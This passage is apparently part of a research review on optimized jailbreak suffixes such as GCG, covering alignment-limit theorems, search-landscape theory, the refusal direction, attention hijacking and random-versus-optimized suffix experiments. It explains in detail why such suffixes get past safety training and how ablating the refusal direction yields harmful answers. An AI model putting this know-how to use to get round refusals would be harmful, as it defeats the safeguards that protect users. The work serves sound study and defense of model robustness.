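Among the random tokens that the search could reach, those with the lowest initial probability did not need noticeably longer prompts than the others. A very low initial probability therefore does not prove that a token is out of reach, which matters for refusals because they work by making compliant openings unlikely. But these were base models without refusal training, and the target was one token, not a full answer. In the 54% of cases that failed, a working prompt may also have existed that the search did not find, since Carlini and colleagues had shown that earlier optimizers missed many solutions known to exist.

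#### Behavior that training makes rare but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove an existence result about behavior. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$,

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+ ,$$

where $\alpha$ may be tiny but not zero. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component become

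$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

A prompt that is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ can therefore overcome a small $\alpha$. If the average log-ratio grows by at least $\beta$ with each sentence drawn from $P_-$, the odds grow exponentially with the prompt's length. Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 (very bad) to +1 and assume that $P_-$ has an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after any prompt. Some prompt of

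$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\right)$$

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. From experiments with Llama models, they suggest that $\log(1/\alpha)$ may be between 18 and 30, and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the required length is roughly one to seven sentences, even though $\alpha$ is between about one in 70 million and one in 10 trillion.

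Any model can be written as a mixture, but the theorem applies only if one component stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Nobody can extract such a component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. Prompts sampled from these versions did change the original chat model's behavior within a few sentences, but they tested traits such as disagreeableness, not compliance with harmful requests. The theorem also concerns prompts several sentences long, whereas a 20-token suffix is about as long as one sentence. Optimized suffixes are also usually gibberish, which neither component is likely to produce.

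### How common working suffixes are

Wolf and colleagues also prove that working prompts can be numerous. They add the assumption that the log-ratio between the two components doesn't vary too much, with a variance below $\sigma^2$ per sentence. A prompt sampled from $P_-$ then works with probability at least $1-\delta$ once its length exceeds both

$$\frac2\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{4\sigma^2}{\beta^2\delta}.$$

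For one behavior, they estimated $\beta=20$ and $\sigma^2=50$. For a 90% success rate, the second expression gives five sentences, and the first gives fewer than five for the values of $\alpha$ above.

The theorem's prompts come from a distribution that already favors bad behavior, so the result does not imply that nine out of ten random suffixes work. If every token is equally likely to be drawn, the theorem gives no reason to expect the suffix to be more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$. How common working suffixes are depends on how the attacker draws them, and none of these theorems gives a figure for uniform draws.

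An attacker who can see scores might still sample at random and keep the best of $N$ draws. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for a thousand draws, 4.9 for a million and 6.1 for a billion. The probability of a score $z$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so for large $N$ the expected best grows only as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Doubling it requires raising the number of draws to roughly its fourth power.

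The table compares this growth with the worked model, in which scores count helped positions and are not normally distributed. The last column assumes the sequential search continues after it reaches ten.

| Evaluations | Expected best of that many normal scores, in standard deviations | Model: most likely best blind draw, in helped positions | Model: average for sequential search, in helped positions |
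|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5 | 20.0 |

Blind sampling is ahead after 100 evaluations because the sequential search started with no helped positions. After 1,000 it is far behind, and the next 999,000 draws add about two helped positions to its best result. The log-probabilities of real suffixes need not be normally distributed, and if high scores were more common than in a normal distribution, the best draw would improve faster. Determining how fast it improves on a given model requires measuring its growth curve.

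### Whether small changes give feedback

Computer scientists have studied searches like the one in the worked model for decades, mostly on strings of bits. The standard test problem is OneMax, where the score is the number of ones and the best string is all ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) explains the usual proof technique, which divides the strings into levels by score and adds up the expected times to leave each level. The worked model uses the same argument.

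The algorithm in their main example flips each of $n$ bits with probability $1/n$ and keeps the result if it is no worse. On OneMax, it needs a number of evaluations proportional to $n\ln n$. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives a precise formula whose first terms are $en\ln n-1.89n$. For 20 bits, the formula gives about 130 evaluations, while blind sampling needs about a million draws on average to hit the all-ones string.

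Lehre and Oliveto contrast OneMax with Needle, in which the all-ones string scores 1 and every other string scores 0. Both problems have the same single solution, but on Needle, testing a string reveals nothing about where the solution is, as in the worked model without partial feedback.

Tokens have thousands of possible values instead of two. Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing (2016), in *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*, extended OneMax to $n$ positions with $r$ values each. If the search changes one random position to a random new value, and $k$ positions are wrong at the start, the expected time is exactly

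$$n(r-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k\right).$$

The worked model corresponds to $n=20$ and $r-1=100$. The search starts with 20 wrong positions and stops when 10 remain. Its time grows in proportion to $r$, so even with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a single helpful token per position, it would need only about 430,000 evaluations, compared with about 6 × 10³⁹ for blind sampling.

The same paper finds much faster searches for ordered values, such as numbers, because the search can favor values near the current one. Token numbers have no useful order of this kind. GCG's gradient speeds up the search differently, by raising the share of candidates that help. If a shortlist raised that share from 1% to 5% in the worked model, the search would take about 270 evaluations instead of 1,340. This is consistent with the experiments in which removing the gradient slowed token search but did not stop it.

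All these run times are based on the assumptions that each position contributes to the score separately, every improvement is visible and the score has no noise. In a transformer, attention mixes information from all positions, so the effect of one token can depend on any of the others.

#### Diminishing returns

One kind of interaction between word choices still allows a guarantee. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies attacks that replace up to $m$ words of a text to make a classifier choose a wrong label. Finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. If the classifier's output were a linear function of the word embeddings, however, the effect of changing one position would not depend on the other changes, and the attacker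 could pick the best positions individually.

Between these extremes are submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. Let $f(S)$ be the best score the attacker can get by changing only the positions in a set $S$. The function is submodular if, whenever $X$ is contained in $Y$ and position $i$ is in neither,

$$f(X\cup\{i\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{i\})-f(Y).$$

A new position then never raises the score more when added to a set than when added to a smaller set inside it. A greedy method that adds the most valuable position at each of $m$ steps obtains at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the gain from the best set of $m$ positions.

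Lei and colleagues proved that two simplified classifiers have this property. The first is a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of words. The proof assumes that the windows don't overlap, the output weights aren't negative, the network has no final softmax step, and no allowed replacement lowers any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. Its memory is a single number, its weights are positive, and its activation function rises ever more slowly.

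Chat models satisfy none of these conditions. They have thousands of internal dimensions and both positive and negative weights, and replacing a token can help one part of the computation while hurting another. Two tokens may also have no effect separately but a large effect together, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Even with a submodular score, 63% of the possible gain might not be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

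In experiments with more realistic classifiers, Lei and colleagues compared three ways of choosing replacements. On a convolutional network that detects fake news, with up to 20% of the words open to change, a method that relied on the gradient's linear estimate succeeded on 12.8% of articles. Measuring the exact score of one replacement at a time raised this to 28.4%. Their own method, which used the gradient to pick up to five positions and then tested combinations of replacements there, succeeded on 45.4% in about a fifth of the time. Testing combinations may have helped because words interact, but the researchers also suggest that part of the benefit came from random noise they had added to the classifier, which sometimes hid the effect of a single word.

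#### Rugged landscapes

Interactions can also remove feedback. Suppose a search in the worked model has reached seven helped positions, and the score won't rise again until it reaches ten. With normal feedback, the last three improvements take about 500 evaluations. Without it, the search has to get all three right in a single step, which takes about 4 million evaluations if it changes three random positions at a time. A search that changes only one token at a time and accepts only improvements will never reach ten. Lehre and Oliveto describe the same difference for searches over bits, where a search that flips one bit per step can get stuck permanently, but one that sometimes flips several will eventually escape, though possibly after a very long time.

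The NK landscape, which Stuart Kauffman devised to study evolution, is biologists' standard model for such obstacles. A string has $N$ positions, and each contributes a random amount to the score, depending on its own value and the values of $K$ others. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) describes the two extremes for strings of bits. When $K=0$, the positions don't interact, and a search that accepts only improvements reaches the best string after about $N/2$ steps. At the largest possible $K$, any change gives the string an unrelated random score. This creates an enormous number of local optima, equivalent to the local minima where GCG gets stuck, and the same search soon stops at one of them.

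At this second extreme, sequential search has no advantage over blind sampling. A neighbor's score is as random as any other string's, so testing 1,000 neighbors is equivalent to testing 1,000 blind draws, and the best score grows just as slowly. A suffix with 639,980 neighbors would have only a one in 639,981 chance of being a local optimum, so the search could continue for a long time, but having found a good suffix would not help it find a better one.

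Which positions interact matters, as well as how many. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, varied the pattern of interactions and found that the distribution of local optima was especially sensitive to it. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) describes the length of an uphill walk from a random start as a convenient measure of ruggedness. Researchers could measure walk length for token suffixes too, although a language model's contributions, unlike those in an NK landscape, are not random.

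Language models probably lie between the extremes. If their scores were fully random from one suffix to the next, guided random search would do no better than blind sampling. If tokens contributed separately, shuffling a suffix would matter only where a token helps in some positions and not in others. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled their triggers, the triggers kept most of their effect on some types of question and almost none on others. Tokens may therefore interact more strongly on some requests than on others, even in the same model.

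*Reward Under Attack* (2026) studied process reward models, which score the steps of a solution to a mathematics problem. For Skywork, one such model with 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers made small changes to sequences of added tokens and recorded the score. The scores were low and scattered around random tokens but formed a wide peak around 100 optimized tokens, with 2.2 times the volume of high-scoring neighbors. The optimization had raised the average score from 0.237 to 0.954.

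A wide peak means that many small changes leave a good sequence good. In the worked model, for example, a suffix with more than ten helped positions can lose one and still succeed. The scattered scores around random tokens suggest that the early part of a search is harder because there is less feedback to follow. The study did not test chat models or refusals, and the same optimization failed on a larger reward model with 7 billion parameters, where the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

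## What optimized suffixes change inside the model, 2024 to 2026

An attacker can see from a low loss that a suffix is working, but not why. To find out, researchers compare what happens inside the model with and without the suffix. Some only record which internal changes accompany a harmful answer. Others make an internal change themselves and check whether the answer changes, which gives stronger evidence of a cause.

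### The refusal direction

At every layer and token position, a transformer holds a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer adds something to the activations, and the final one at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a part of the activations that controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

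$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}} .$$

They did this at each layer and at each template token. Template tokens are the markers that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. For each model, they kept the single difference that best controlled refusal on other instructions. If $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length 1, the following operation, called ablation, removes it from an activation $x$:

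$$x'=x-\hat r\,\hat r^\top x .$$

Suppose the model that refuses questions about cake had activations of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for questions about cake and (1, 2) for other questions. The difference is (4, 0), so $\hat r$ is (1, 0). If a request for a sponge recipe has the activation (6, 3), ablation changes it to (0, 3). The second number, which might encode that the user wants a recipe, stays the same.

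Ablating the direction at all layers and positions made the models refuse far less. On Llama 3 8B, the share of responses with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a classifier considered safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga. Because these experiments changed the activations directly, they are good evidence that the direction controls refusal in the models tested.

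The refusal direction may not be the only thing that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues also edited the weights so that the models could no longer produce the direction, which has the same effect as ablation. On HarmBench, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but with only 22.6% with its default one. The edited Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% either way. It is also unclear whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger. The direction also appears on harmful instructions in models without any refusal training, which suggests that safety training builds on a distinction the model already makes.

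### One optimized suffix and 128 random ones

Arditi and colleagues then compared an optimized suffix with random ones on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their models. They generated 100 suffixes of 20 tokens with GCG and picked one that worked on a wide range of requests. They ran the model on each of 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused: with no suffix, with the optimized suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They also ran it on 128 harmless instructions. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last position. The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

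Similarity to the refusal direction was very high for harmful instructions and stayed high with a random 20-token suffix, so adding random tokens is not enough to suppress that direction. The optimized suffix reduced the similarity to about the level of harmless instructions.

The researchers traced part of this effect to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. They examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend mostly to the instruction, but with the optimized suffix they shifted much of their attention to the suffix and contributed far less to the refusal direction. Random suffixes had much less effect on the heads' attention and on their contribution to the refusal direction.

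This evidence is observational and comes from one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues wanted to study more, but had difficulty finding suffixes that worked across requests and models. They also chose the optimized suffix because it worked, but did not select among the random ones. A random suffix that got past the refusal might have lowered the similarity just as much. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a successful suffix, which may not be specific to optimization.

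In other work from 2023, Zou and colleagues found that optimized suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because a suffix could then keep it from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful.

### Tests with 10,000 suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the same effect with many more suffixes. They ran GCG 100 times for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests on each of four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tested every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal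 and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, likewise report that suffixes optimized on one request and one model often work on others.

For each combination, Ball and colleagues measured how far the suffix pushed the activation away from the refusal direction,

$$\Delta=\langle a_{\text{request}},r\rangle-\langle a_{\text{request+suffix}},r\rangle .$$

In the cake example, a suffix that changes the activation from (6, 3) to (2, 4) has a push of 24 − 8 = 16. It also shifts the activation by 1 at right angles to the refusal direction. The researchers measured shifts of this kind separately.

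Suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 35 on Llama 2, 18 on Vicuna, 13 on Qwen 2.5 and 3.6 on Llama 3.2. When the researchers analyzed all the measures together, push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where how strongly the request activated the refusal direction without a suffix predicted success better. Shifts at right angles to the refusal direction helped on two models and hurt on the other two. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

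These results are correlations, but Ball and colleagues also tried a small intervention on Llama 3.2, adding a term to GCG's loss that rewarded a larger push. Of the six strengths they tried, the best raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and two others lowered it to about 1%. The improvement is small, and they picked the best strength from the same results, so this adds little to the correlational evidence.

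### Why a short target string is enough

The refusal direction helps determine how a reply begins, which is also where safety training has most of its effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with an apology and a refusal.

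When researchers began the reply of Llama 2's chat model with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. The rate rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40, so the first few tokens had most of the effect.

The paper attributes this to the training data. People who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, it soon opens with a refusal almost every time, so the training rarely penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening.

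The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product,

$$p(h\mid x)=p(h_{1:k}\mid x)\;p(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{1:k}),$$

where $h_{1:k}$ is the opening and $h_{>k}$ is the rest. Shallow training makes the first factor very small and barely changes the second. In the cake example, the target string at first had a probability of 0.009. Suppose that after this opening, the model goes on to give a full recipe 60% of the time. The chance of getting a recipe this way is 0.5%. If a suffix raises the probability of the opening to 0.9, the chance rises to 54%, although the search has never scored a word of the recipe. This is why GCG can use a short target string that is easy to write for any request, instead of a complete harmful answer.

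To test this explanation, the researchers trained Llama 2's chat model further on 256 examples of replies that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. The table gives success rates in percent before and after this training.

| Attack | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
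| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The training changed the model directly, so the experiment supports the view that shallow training causes some of GCG's success. But GCG kept 50% of its original success rate on the HEx-PHI requests and 29% on the AdvBench requests, while supplying the opening of the reply almost stopped working as an attack. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the suffix stays in the input throughout the reply and can keep suppressing refusal after the opening.

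*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports another training method that affects tokens deeper in the response. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed tokens at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. The paper uses this to explain why its models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the response.

### The route from the suffix to the reply

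In these models, the activations at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request that precedes it. Before the reply begins, the suffix can affect only the activations of the template tokens that follow it, and those at the last template token determine the first token of the reply.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the template tokens that normally open a reply into the middle of one and examines their activations. A linear classifier could tell from these activations whether the text was harmful. The activations of the reply's own tokens gave a much weaker signal, so the model's representation of harm seems easiest to read at the template tokens.

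Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, showed that GCG's success depends on information flowing from the suffix to the final template tokens. They tested this with two interventions. Attention knockout blocked the template tokens from attending to the suffix, and patching copied internal values from one run of the model into another.

The knockout result follows partly from the architecture. With this route closed, the suffix has almost no way to influence the first token of the reply, and a model that starts by refusing usually keeps refusing. Patching is more informative because it can test whether the information carried by this route is enough to change the reply.

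The researchers also measured how much of the information reaching the template tokens came from the suffix. In a given layer, attention adds to position $i$ the sum

$$a_i=\sum_j\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{ij}\,W^{h}x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself), $W^h$ is the matrix that head $h$ applies to it, and $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The sum can be split into the parts that come from the request, the suffix and the template. The dominance score measures how much the suffix's part contributes to the total. It depends on the content a head transfers as well as on the attention weight, so a token with a modest weight can still contribute a lot.

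GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance, an effect the researchers call hijacking. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. This may be partly because a suffix that supplies most of the information at the template tokens leaves less room for information from the request, so its effect depends less on what the request says.

Two interventions support the idea that the suffix's dominance helps the attack succeed. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened this dominance while the model was running, the attack success rate fell by at least half, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. When they changed the optimization to favor dominance, the resulting suffixes worked on more requests, up to five times as many in some cases. They studied only GCG suffixes, so other attacks may work differently.

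### Where the added tokens stand

The route from the suffix to the template tokens can't explain every GCG attack, because the same optimization also works when the added tokens come before the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized tokens for each position on five models with about 7 billion parameters, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. They also tried each finished string in the other position. The table gives success rates in percent. "Either position" counts a request if the string worked in at least one position.

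| Model | Optimized in front, tested there | Same strings, either position | Optimized at the end, tested there | Same strings, either position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 2 | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Neither the front nor the end of the prompt was the better position on all models. Moving a string helped most on Vicuna, where 16 requests failed with the tokens in front and succeeded with the same tokens at the end. Moving a string had a larger effect when it was optimized on one model and used on another. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original position, and on 73% when success in either position counted.

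However, the second figure allows two attempts per request, and the experiment did not include random strings in the same two positions. Vicuna also answers many harmful requests without any attack. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying a second variation of the request rather than from the optimized tokens.

Eddoubi and colleagues also measured attention from the target string's tokens to the added tokens and to the request. When the added tokens were at the end, they received more attention in the later layers, as in the earlier studies. When they were at the front, the request received more attention in most layers, even in successful attacks, so an attack can succeed without high attention to the added tokens.

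This result is consistent with the hijacking account but limits it to suffixes. Tokens in front of a request can change the request's activations, so they can influence the model indirectly when it attends to the request. Eddoubi and colleagues also used a different measure, average attention weights during the target string, whereas the dominance score describes contributions to the template tokens before the reply begins. This part of the evidence is observational, because neither the attention weights nor the comparison of positions involved changing the model's attention.

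### How many of the tokens matter

*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a suffix needs all its tokens. This version of GCG gives each token a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the token's embedding. The optimization lowers the loss and the average mask together, so a token keeps a high mask only if it helps the attack enough. The method deletes tokens with low masks and restores them if the loss rises.

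The method could delete only a few tokens. On 50 AdvBench requests and three models (Vicuna 7B and two sizes of Llama 2), it removed an average of 4.1% of a 20-token suffix (less than one token) and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix (about two tokens). The largest cut was from 30 tokens to 18. Punctuation and function words tended to have lower mask values than words with more meaning.

The average success rate stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones. With 50 requests per model, a drop this small could be due to chance. The judge only checked for refusal phrases, so the test might also have missed a decline in answer quality.

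Deleting tokens tests their effect directly, and Mu and colleagues' results show that GCG rarely leaves many tokens with no effect on the loss, at least on these older models. The results don't show that every remaining token is necessary for the attack to succeed. Mu and colleagues restored a token if its removal raised the loss, but a slightly higher loss need not turn a success into a failure. They also deleted tokens during the optimization, when the others could still adapt, so removing the same tokens from a finished suffix might do more damage.

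### Optimizing against the refusal direction

If successful suffixes suppress the refusal direction, a search could aim for that directly, without a target string. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) tried this on Llama 2 7B. It kept GCG's token search but replaced the loss with the squared size of the activation's component along the refusal direction. One version measured this at a single layer and position, and another averaged it over all layers and positions. Each search ran for 200 iterations and produced one suffix for many requests. The table gives each method's success rate on new requests, in percent, according to three judges.

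| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard classifier | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG with a target string | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction at one layer and position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Direction at all layers and positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Ablation of the direction, no suffix | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The suffix optimized against the refusal direction everywhere eliminated refusal phrases almost as often as ablating the direction did, but the HarmBench classifier almost never labeled the resulting replies harmful. The replies mostly left out the usual apologies but didn't provide what the request asked for.

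Cakar and colleagues suggest that the broader objective did better because refusal is spread across layers and positions, but add that it may simply have given the search a more useful gradient. The HarmBench results support neither explanation, since the narrower objective scored 4% there and the broader one 1%. The comparison with GCG is also limited to a short search. GCG's shared suffixes did much better on the same model in tests by Mazeika and colleagues.

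*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* found a similar gap. It searches for token suffixes that reproduce the effect on activations of adding a chosen vector to the model's internal state. The suffixes worked almost perfectly for the vector that makes a model answer in German. For the vector that suppresses refusal, they usually avoided refusal phrases but had only partial success according to the HarmBench classifier. The thesis also applied that classifier to the published outputs of an earlier attack of this type and found a much lower success rate than the original paper had reported.

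The high rate for ablation shows that removing the refusal direction can be enough to get harmful answers from Llama 2. A suffix can't remove the direction as cleanly, because changing a token alters many parts of the activations at once, possibly including those the model needs to give a relevant answer. A loss that measures only the refusal direction doesn't penalize such damage. A target string that repeats the request at least favors suffixes that keep the model on the subject.

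## Random and optimized suffixes compared as budgets grow, 2024 to 2026

The most direct comparisons of blind sampling and sequential search use text classifiers, which are easier to fool than chatbots trained to refuse. Researchers studying refusals have either tested very few blindly sampled suffixes or sampled something other than random tokens.

### Redrawing the whole suffix

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared GCG with a blind attack called RandomToken, which appends ten tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and runs the model. If the attempt fails, RandomToken redraws all ten tokens and tries again, until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

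The researchers used two families of open models, Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into classifiers by training each one on 20,000 examples of a task. There were six such tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a movie review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
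- checking whether two passwords match
- picking the longer of two words

An attack succeeds if it makes the classifier mislabel an input that it had labeled correctly. Only a seventh task, which asked Qwen2.5's chat models harmful questions, involved refusals. The RandomToken results cover only the Pythia classifiers.

On spam, reviews and passwords, GCG ran for 10 iterations with 128 candidates each, giving it 1,280 evaluations, the same number as RandomToken. On the other three tasks, GCG ran for only two iterations, or 256 evaluations, so RandomToken had five times as many. Howe and colleagues present the RandomToken results as curves for each task rather than comparing them directly with GCG. For both attacks, success rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute. Larger models were often harder to attack, but not on every task.

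If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\kappa$ the compute, the researchers fit a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b .$$

With $a=1$, an attack that succeeds on 1% of texts would succeed on 9% with ten times the compute, 50% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times.

A smooth rise like this does not require an attack that learns from earlier attempts. Suppose a blind draw works on a given text with probability $p$, and $p$ varies from text to text, following an exponential distribution with a small mean $m$. The average success rate after $K$ draws is then very nearly

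$$1-\int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-p/m}}{m}\,e^{-pK}\,dp=\frac{Km}{1+Km},$$

so the odds are $Km$, which gives a straight line with $a=1$. If $p$ were 1% for every text, success would instead rise to 63% after 100 draws and 99.996% after 1,000. The curve for blind sampling flattens because the texts that are easy to attack fall first, as they do in a guided search.

### How close random draws come to GCG

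*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that allow a direct comparison. It covers three of the same classification tasks, with 100 texts attacked per task. GCG again had 1,280 evaluations, but RandomToken had only 500.

An upper limit can be calculated for how much the missing 780 draws could have helped. If a text survives 500 draws with probability $x$, it survives 1,280 with probability $x^{2.56}$. If an attack's expected success rate after 500 draws is $s$, the average of $x$ over all texts is $1-s$, and the average of $x^{2.56}$ is at least $(1-s)^{2.56}$. The expected success rate after 1,280 draws is therefore at most $1-(1-s)^{2.56}$. The table shows this limit next to the published success rates, all in percent.

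| Classifier and task | Trained against GCG | Random, 500 draws | Random, limit for 1,280 draws | GCG, 1,280 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reviews | no | 93 | 100 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, reviews | no | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Pythia 1.4B, reviews | no | 73 | 96 | 97 |
| Pythia 1.4B, spam | no | 55 | 87 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reviews | yes | 8 | 19 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, reviews | yes | 7 | 17 | 35 |
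| Pythia 1.4B, reviews | yes | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| Pythia 1.4B, spam | yes | 3 | 8 | 11 |

On movie reviews, random sampling almost matched GCG against two of the three untrained classifiers, using fewer than half as many evaluations. The 24-point gap on Pythia might nearly disappear with equal budgets. GCG's lead on spam is probably real, because random sampling trails by 9 points even under the assumption most favorable to it.

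These classifiers are easy to attack because they choose between two labels, so a suffix only has to push one number past a threshold. In the earlier worked model, random sampling does best when a single helpful token is enough, which may be nearly true of an undefended classifier.

The second half of the table covers classifiers that had been adversarially trained on GCG's own suffixes, much as R2D2 had. GCG still kept much more of its success than RandomToken on Llama 3.1, where it scored 58% and random draws could have reached at most 19%. With 100 texts, the last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

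On Qwen2.5, however, random suffixes outperformed GCG against one defense. He and colleagues also designed a defense that needs less computation, which trains small corrections to the model's activations. Against it, 500 random draws succeeded on 38% of reviews, while ten iterations of GCG succeeded on only 26%. The researchers suggest that the random suffixes exploited a tendency to switch from "negative" to "positive" that GCG did not fully expose.

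Random and optimized suffixes also respond differently to the same defense. When He and colleagues extended their corrections on Pythia from the last token to the last 20 tokens, GCG's success rate fell from 61% to 26%, while RandomToken's rate, which was already low, barely changed.

### Training on random suffixes

Adversarial training is another way to compare random and optimized suffixes. If optimized suffixes were just random ones that happened to work, a model trained to withstand many random suffixes should also withstand optimized ones.

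Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers on RandomToken's suffixes and then attacked them with 128 iterations of GCG. For small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. The training helped larger models less. They suspect that small models learned a simple rule for spotting unexpected text at the end of the input, which did not help larger models as much.

Training on GCG's suffixes worked far better than training on random ones. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training, each adding 200 newly attacked examples. Further rounds brought it below 5%. The contrast suggests that optimized suffixes exploit weaknesses that random ones rarely reveal, although the models tested were classifiers, not chat models.

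On spam, an attack that used a millionth of the compute of Pythia's original training succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. Success still rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute. For any given model size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's training compute by using less than twice as much compute as before. This was harder against larger models, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large ones might eventually give the defender the advantage.

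### One blind suffix per request

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* compared a single suffix per request, drawn uniformly at random, with 25 iterations of GCG. The GCG runs used either exact gradients or the paper's faster predicted ones. The table gives success rates in percent on 320 HarmBench requests and 100 from JailbreakBench.

| Requests and model | One blind suffix | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
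|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-4B | under 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| HarmBench, Llama 2 7B | 8.1 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
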